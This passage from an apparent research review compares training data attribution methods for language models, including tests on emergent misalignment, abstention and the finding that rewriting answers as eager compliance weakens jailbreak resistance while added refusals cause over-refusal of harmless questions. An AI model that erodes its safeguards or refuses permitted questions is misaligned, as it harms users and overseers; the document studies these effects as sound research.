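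Most of the properties were grammatical. For example, a model should prefer "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", and "I'm not playing anymore" to "I'm playing anymore". The others were facts such as the capital of Poland. Each training sentence's score was its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one. The table shows the largest share of the top ten sentences that had the property, for models trained on about 5 billion tokens.

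| Property | Best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 51% | About the same |
| Words like "anymore" that require a negation | 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns ("himself") | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain text | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

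Keyword search succeeded on reflexive pronouns, probably because the two versions differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting the scores amounts to searching for that one word.

K-FAC worked best for grammar and TrackStar for facts. Cosine similarity between gradients, with no curvature correction, was the weakest overall, which supports Hong and colleagues' finding that better curvature estimates improve the scores. The eigenvalue correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC made no clear difference here, although it helped considerably in the small networks Hong and colleagues tested.

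Many of the other retrieved sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two names and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think these ranked highly because normalising gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text.

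The results for facts come from a small sample. Removing the sentences that mention both names, and some that mention only one, lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, which left 52 usable facts for the mixed corpus and 261 for Wikipedia. As in Park and colleagues' experiment with mT5-small, the models could still produce most facts without the texts presumed to have taught them. Users also rarely have an incorrect version of a sentence to compare with the correct one. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked about as well for facts and two of the grammatical properties, but not for reflexive pronouns or words like "anymore".

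### How far the methods agree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, also from November 2026, compares 12 methods with each other instead of with a known answer. The methods are based on gradients, internal activations, separate text-embedding models or shared words. They were tested on seven language models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned with LoRA on five data sets. For each of the 35 combinations of model and data set, the methods scored 1,000 random training texts.

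Methods of different types agreed little. Rank correlations between gradient methods and embedding methods were negligible. The study also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random texts another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Only methods of the same type consistently predicted each other's rankings with more than 75% accuracy. Across types, accuracy exceeded 65% only between word-based and embedding-based methods. Using keyword search or embeddings to narrow down a corpus before computing influence scores is therefore risky.

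Plain gradient methods and influence functions with a Hessian predicted each other's choices well, but their rankings were almost uncorrelated. The study concludes that methods can agree on pairs of texts without agreeing on the whole ranking. But two methods that order 75% of random pairs the same way have a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.5, which is not negligible. A likelier explanation is that the prediction test fits a separate weight for each query, and this weight can be negative, so a ranking that exactly reverses another counts as perfectly predictable. Rankings that agree for some queries and are reversed for others would then give high predictability and an average correlation near zero. Such methods are not interchangeable when the goal is to find out whether a text helped or harmed an answer.

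### Reading activations instead of gradients

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, estimate influence from a model's activations. Their method draws many overlapping subsets of the training data and learns a small correction to the model's output for each one:

corrected output = o(x) + B(h(x)) aₖ

Here o(x) is the original output (before conversion to probabilities), h(x) is the activations in one layer, B is a small network shared by all subsets, and aₖ is a matrix for subset k. Training makes each correction improve predictions on its own subset while leaving other predictions mostly unchanged. Each correction is meant to imitate further training on its subset.

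For a query, STRIDE applies each correction and records the drop in loss. It then turns these drops into one score per example using the same kind of regression as datamodels, but with outputs from simulated models instead of retrained ones.

Dagli and colleagues compared methods by their LDS on pretrained models, using 256 subsets of the data and 500 queries. AirRep is a text encoder trained to predict influence.

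| Method | 286 million parameters | 897 million | 1.38 billion | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (keywords) | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 8.3 |
| GTE (text embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3.0 |
| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52.3 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.144 | – | 116.1 |
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 9.9 |

STRIDE was the most accurate at every size and took about a fifth of LoGra's time. But all the scores were low, and at 1.38 billion parameters ordinary text embeddings did better than LoGra. The experiments ran on a single H100 processor. Training the largest model in full 256 times on it would take about three years, so each run used for the test was probably trained on only a small part of the data. For Qwen2.5-0.5B fine-tuned on four instruction data sets, STRIDE scored between 0.16 and 0.40 and LoGra between 0.07 and 0.25. AirRep scored higher than STRIDE on two of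 the four.

The same work shows how similarity can be mistaken for influence. The researchers added copies of mathematics problems to a model's fine-tuning data and used AirRep to search for the copy of each test problem. AirRep found the copy for 90% of the problems the model had memorised and 94% of those it hadn't, so it detected the matching text whether or not training on it had had any effect.

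### Training on the answer and watching the data

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) present a method called DABGO in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. DABGO makes two copies of the model and trains them for ten steps each, one to make the query more likely and the other to make it less likely. A training text's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

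This is closely related to influence functions. Each step moves the parameters by (α/N) F⁻¹∇L(q, θ), where α is the learning rate, N the number of training texts and F a diagonal approximation of the curvature. For one small step in each direction, the difference in the loss on z is therefore about

(2α/N) |∇L(z, θ)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L(q, θ)|

which is proportional to the size of the ordinary influence score. DABGO doesn't need any gradients for the training texts at scoring time, but every new query requires computing the loss on all of them twice. Taking the absolute value also hides whether a text helped or harmed.

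Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on two GPT-2-style models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and the other on 2 million tokens of literature. In a variant of the tail-patch test, they took one training step on the top-ranked texts together and measured the relative change in the query's probability, whether up or down.

| Method | Wikipedia, top text | Wikipedia, top 10 | Literature, top text | Literature, top 10 |
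|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random texts | 2% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| BM25 | 159% | 57% | 76% | 103% |
| TrackStar | 4% | 9% | 62% | 56% |
| Gecko | 44% | 30% | 128% | 216% |
| DABGO | 134% | 78% | 98% | 355% |

These percentages are not comparable with those of Chang and colleagues, who trained on one text at a time and let increases and decreases cancel out in the average. Still, it is striking that TrackStar did hardly better than random texts here, when it had beaten keyword search on an 8-billion-parameter model. Berdoz and colleagues used far smaller models, took whole generated sentences as queries, and left out TrackStar's correction for shared wording, so the result may reflect this setup more than TrackStar in general.

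They also removed the top 20, 50 or 100 texts for four literary queries and retrained the model from scratch. Loss on the queries rose most when the removed texts were the ones DABGO had chosen. This test is better evidence than the tail-patch variant, but it covers only four queries.

### The largest models tested

The table lists the largest model for each kind of check, including those from earlier work.

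| Check | Largest model (parameters) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the PBRF, the local quantity that influence functions approximate | 810 million | Grosse and colleagues |
| Pretraining again without a chosen property | About 350 million | Sindlinger and colleagues |
| LDS for pretraining data | 1.38 billion | Dagli and colleagues |
| LDS for fine-tuning data | 2 billion | Ilyas and Engstrom |
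| Fine-tuning again without single texts | 7 billion | Liu and colleagues |
| Finding planted examples | 8 billion | Jiao and colleagues |
| Tail-patch | 8 billion | Chang and colleagues |
| Finding texts that state a fact | 35 billion | Ruis and colleagues |

The last result comes from a 2025 study, described by Sindlinger and colleagues, that applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. A document supporting the fact was among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. For the 52-billion-parameter model that Grosse and colleagues studied, the evidence that the scores are accurate consists of the retrieved texts and how plausible they look.

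## Does changing the highest-scoring examples change what a model does?

Developers often want influence scores so that they can change a model by changing its training data. Researchers can test this use directly by picking training examples by score, removing, repeating or rewriting them, and training again. Making the same change to random examples shows how much the choice of examples matters. Comparing against examples picked by a method that takes less compute, such as keyword search, shows whether the gradients were worth computing.

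A method can pass this test without accurate scores. If a tenth of the examples in a data set are harmful, any method that ranks most of them in the top tenth will pass, even if the order within that tenth is random. Finding mislabelled images with TracIn needed only this kind of rough ranking. A method with accurate scores can also fail, because removing a few hundred examples may change the model very little when thousands of others have the same effect.

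### Choosing fine-tuning data with LESS

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, used checkpoint gradients to choose fine-tuning data for a particular skill. The user supplies a few examples of the skill, and the method looks for the 5% of a large pool of instructions and answers that would most reduce the loss on them. TracIn assumes plain gradient descent, so LESS replaces the training example's gradient with the step that Adam would take:

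score of z on q = Σ ηᵢ cos(∇L(q, θᵢ), Γ(z, θᵢ)), summed over the checkpoints i

Here Γ(z, θᵢ) is m/√v after Adam has added the gradient of z to its running averages m and v.

LESS selects all its training data in advance, but the checkpoints and running averages it uses for selection depend on that data. Selecting during training with a short look-ahead avoids this problem. Xia and colleagues instead get the checkpoints and averages by fine-tuning the model with LoRA for four passes through a random 5% of the pool. They then compute every candidate's gradient at each of the four checkpoints and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. If the target has several parts, such as different languages, they use each candidate's highest score on any part.

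The pool contained about 270,000 examples. The targets were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), TyDi QA (reading-comprehension questions in nine languages) and BBH (reasoning problems). The table shows test results for Llama-2-7B.

| Fine-tuning data | MMLU | TyDi QA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| Top 5% by keyword search | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| Top 5% by activation similarity | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
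| Top 5% by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Whole pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

The LESS results are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7 points. Across three models and three targets, LESS beat random selection by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and it beat training on the whole pool in five of the nine cases.

These gains didn't depend on precise scores. Llama-2-7B's scores chose data for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B about as well as those models' own scores did. Even Pythia-14M, which could not do the tasks itself, chose useful data for much larger Pythia models. But the first round of training mattered. Using gradients from the original Llama-2-7B gave an average result of 46.2, hardly better than the 46.0 for random data, while the full method reached 49.3. (The variant without that training also had to use plain gradients instead of Adam's steps.)

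Later comparisons were less favourable to LESS. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 for each of seven tests. LESS averaged 44.2, compared with 40.9 to 42.2 for random selection. RDS+, which compares the model's last-layer activations and needs no gradients, averaged 46.4. Xia and colleagues had tested an activation method that used only the last token, while RDS+ takes a weighted average over the whole text, so the earlier comparison probably understated how well activation methods can work.

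Ivison and colleagues ran random selection three times and every other method once, so small differences on single tests mean little. But on programming problems, LESS scored 19.6, well below the 27.0 for random data. LESS took too much compute to run on their full pool of 5.8 million examples. On that pool, RDS+ rose to 50.5 while random selection stayed at about 41.

In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) sorted a pool of training examples into ten groups by similarity to the target examples, then trained Llama-2-7B separately on 500 examples from each group. When they measured similarity with LESS's gradients, the loss on the target examples rose steadily from the most similar group to the least similar. When they used activations or text embeddings, similarity hardly predicted the loss. Yet on four of five tests, training on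 the group most similar by text embeddings gave better results than training on the group most similar by LESS, despite a much higher loss on the target examples.

The gradients therefore identify examples that lower the loss, as the theory predicts. But a lower loss on a few sample answers doesn't always mean more correct answers. In runs with three seeds and 500 to 10,000 selected examples, LESS always had the lowest loss but gave the best results on only three of the five tests. Random selection often caught up as the number of examples grew. When Nayak and colleagues switched to a different pool, activations and embeddings matched or beat LESS on the tests.

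Rougher gradients seem to be enough for this purpose. *LESSER* (2026) uses only the output layer's gradients. On Llama-2-7B, its similarity scores predicted the loss on the target with an average rank correlation of 0.86, close to that of LESS, and the selected data gave competitive test results.

### Scoring examples against a trait

A developer who wants to know why a model has become malicious may not care about any one malicious answer. Tracing a single answer can also mislead the developer. In one case, a model advised a user to take violent revenge and mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Influence functions traced this answer to training text about legal terms and tax relief.

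Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore replace the query's loss with the strength of a trait inside the model. They use a vector v that represents the trait, such as "evil", in the activations of one layer. If a(q, θ) is the model's activation vector on a text q, the score of a training example z is

−∇(v·a(q, θ))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A positive score predicts that giving z more weight would move the activations further towards the trait. The method still needs a text q, but the score no longer depends on its exact wording.

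Two much quicker methods leave out the Hessian and the parameter gradients. Projection difference takes the activations on the training answer, subtracts those on the model's own answer to the same instruction, and measures how far the result points along v. The vector filter does the same without the subtraction. Kowal and colleagues derive both from Concept Influence by replacing two large matrices with the identity. This is a drastic simplification and doesn't guarantee similar rankings. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference 142 and Concept Influence 1,170, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian.

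For the main test, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four data sets, each half ordinary and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Another language model rated the fine-tuned model's answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. They then removed examples from either the top or the bottom of each ranking and fine-tuned again.

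In every case, removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the rating. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make the model more evil than training on all of them. For insecure code, the rating rose from about 1 to about 10. Concept Influence gave the clearest separation on all four data sets.

The two quick methods beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, but they were less reliable on the maths mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so the model's activations on it may not point towards the trait, even if training on it makes the model worse. Estimating the effect of training, instead of inspecting the text, is most useful for examples like these.

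Comparing the two ends of a ranking shows whether the scores point in the right direction, but not how much better it is to remove examples by score than at random. The task was also fairly easy, since half of each data set was bad by design and a rough ranking could separate the halves.

On ordinary data, the vector filter did best, though it needs the least compute. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. When fine-tuned on only the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest, the model still scored 67, and its evil rating was 0.8. However, these evil ratings are all near the bottom of the scale, so the harm was small.

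### Tracing one part of a network

Influence functions can also explain how training data shaped a single component of a model. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied attention heads, which move information between tokens in a transformer. One kind, the induction head, continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head raises the probability that "B" comes next.

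The researchers measured how strongly an induction head promoted the correct next token in random sequences that repeat. To score training texts, they used this measure in place of the query's loss and computed gradients and EK-FAC curvature only for the head's own parameters. The highest-scoring texts were full of repetition, such as XML files, LaTeX and strings like "AczgAczgAczg".

They tested the scores by retraining Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. For the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 texts from the thousand training steps during which the head formed, and selected the 100,000 with the highest scores. In one run they ignored the gradients from these texts, and in another they inserted extra copies shortly before the head formed. The seeds and the order of the other data stayed the same.

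Ignoring the highest-scoring texts delayed the formation of the induction head, and repeating them sped it up. Doing the same to random texts had almost no effect. In the 14-million-parameter model, the largest change in any head's induction score was about 0.1, compared with a score of 0.4 to 0.5 for a fully formed head. In the largest model, some heads got weaker and others stronger, which partly compensated for the changes.

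Chen and colleagues also compared the selected texts with others matched for repeated word sequences, subject area and predictability. The selected texts still had the largest effect, so the scores reflected more than simple repetition. The ranking was also highly consistent across random seeds.

The selected texts affect how fast the model learns a skill that almost any large sample of text would teach it. The head eventually reached a similar strength with or without them, and it kept developing even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the data during the period when it formed. The researchers' conclusion that the selected texts are necessary for the head to develop therefore seems too strong.

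A rough ranking was again enough to be useful. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 highest-scoring texts and write programs that generate similar texts. Adding this artificial data to training raised induction scores by 10% to 16% at all four model sizes. For the largest model, data based on patterns found with the smallest model raised the score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for patterns found with the largest model itself.

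### Rewriting instead of reweighting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several changes to the same examples. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They computed EK-FAC scores for 64,000 fine-tuning examples, using 300 unanswerable questions with suitable refusals as the query. They then took the 1,600 examples (2.5%) with the highest scores, which should encourage abstention, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which should discourage it.

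For each group, they deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and replaced the answers. The new answers were either refusals or, meant to have the opposite effect, eager phrases such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." Every run started from the same base model and used the same data order.

Deleting or doubling the examples had weak and inconsistent effects. Neither reliably beat making the same change to random examples, and some runs moved the model in the wrong direction. Giving the examples other weights didn't help, and neither did changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600. Rewriting the examples worked much better. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after the researchers replaced answers with refusals.

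| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting the more effective of the two selected groups raised abstention by 14 to 21 percentage points, compared with up to 5 for random examples. The models also refused more questions that they should have answered, but their overall accuracy changed little. Luo and colleagues used several random sets, but they don't report repeating the runs on the selected examples with different training seeds, so the agreement across four models is better evidence than the exact size of any one gain.

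### Why rewriting has a larger effect

As with duplicates, deleting an example has little effect when the remaining data contains the same information. Suppose the one-parameter model, which outputs the mean of its training data, has 1,000 examples that are all 5. Deleting 25 of them or doubling their weight leaves the mean at 5. Changing the 25 to 0 lowers the mean to 4.875, because the changed examples add information that the data did not already contain.

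Under the influence formula, the predicted effect of replacing an answer is the new example's score minus the old one's. A fine-tuned model often fits the original answer fairly well but gives a much lower probability to a refusal of an ordinary instruction, so the refusal tends to have a larger gradient. When Luo and colleagues recomputed the scores with refusals in place of the original answers, the examples that had been predicted to discourage abstention now had positive scores.

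This also helps explain why deletion worked in the emergent misalignment experiments, where the researchers had planted the bad examples and the rest of the data trained the model to do the opposite. Abstention probably has no such concentrated source in a general fine-tuning set. Chen and colleagues could see the effect of deletion in the Pythia experiments mainly because they measured the induction head while it was still forming.

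But redundancy may not be the only reason deletion failed. EK-FAC may also have estimated the effects of deletion poorly. Ilyas and Engstrom's exact derivatives show that the effects of small removals can be predictable in a carefully repeated training run, even for a language model. Luo and colleagues' experiment can't separate the two explanations because it includes no scores more accurate than EK-FAC's for comparison.

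### Whether the rewriting results support the scores

It doesn't matter which 25 examples one changes in the toy model, but the choice did matter in the language models, so rewriting alone can't explain the gains in abstention. On OLMo2-1B, Luo and colleagues also rewrote examples chosen by TRAK, gradient dot products, gradient cosines, gradient length, training loss and a probe for unanswerable questions. Rewriting the examples chosen by influence functions had the largest lasting effect. The probe matched influence functions early on when the new answers discouraged abstention, but did much worse when the new answers encouraged it. Many of the examples it chose probably contained refusals already, leaving little to change. The comparison didn't include keyword search or text embeddings, which might also find instructions that resemble unanswerable questions.

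However, an influence score predicts what happens when the original answer gets more or less weight, and that prediction failed. Rewriting answers as refusals doesn't use the score's sign, and it increased abstention at both ends of the ranking. In three of the four models, it worked better on the lowest-scoring examples. Ranking examples by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, also worked well. The experiment therefore supports using large positive or negative scores to find instructions that matter for a behaviour, but not using them to predict whether the existing answers help or harm.

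The ranking doesn't have to be exact either. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared only 41.5% of their 1,600 highest-scoring examples. But when Luo and colleagues used OLMo2-1B's ranking to choose examples for the other three models, rewriting those examples generally worked much better than rewriting random ones.

For refusing harmful requests, the new answers mattered more than the choice of which examples to change. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B and measured its safety on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Replacing answers with eager agreement lowered the safety score from 0.79 to 0.33 when they changed the highest-scoring examples, and to 0.35 when they changed random ones. The choice of examples made more difference on another test, WildGuardTest, where the safety score fell from 0.94 to 0.51 for the highest-scoring examples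 and to 0.68 for random ones.

Changing the examples with the highest influence scores had a strong effect on refusal. Adding refusals to these examples raised the WildJailbreak score to 0.88, while adding them to random examples left it at 0.80. But the model also became too cautious, refusing questions it should have answered. Its score on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, fell from 0.52 to 0.25, compared with 0.50 after the same change to random examples.
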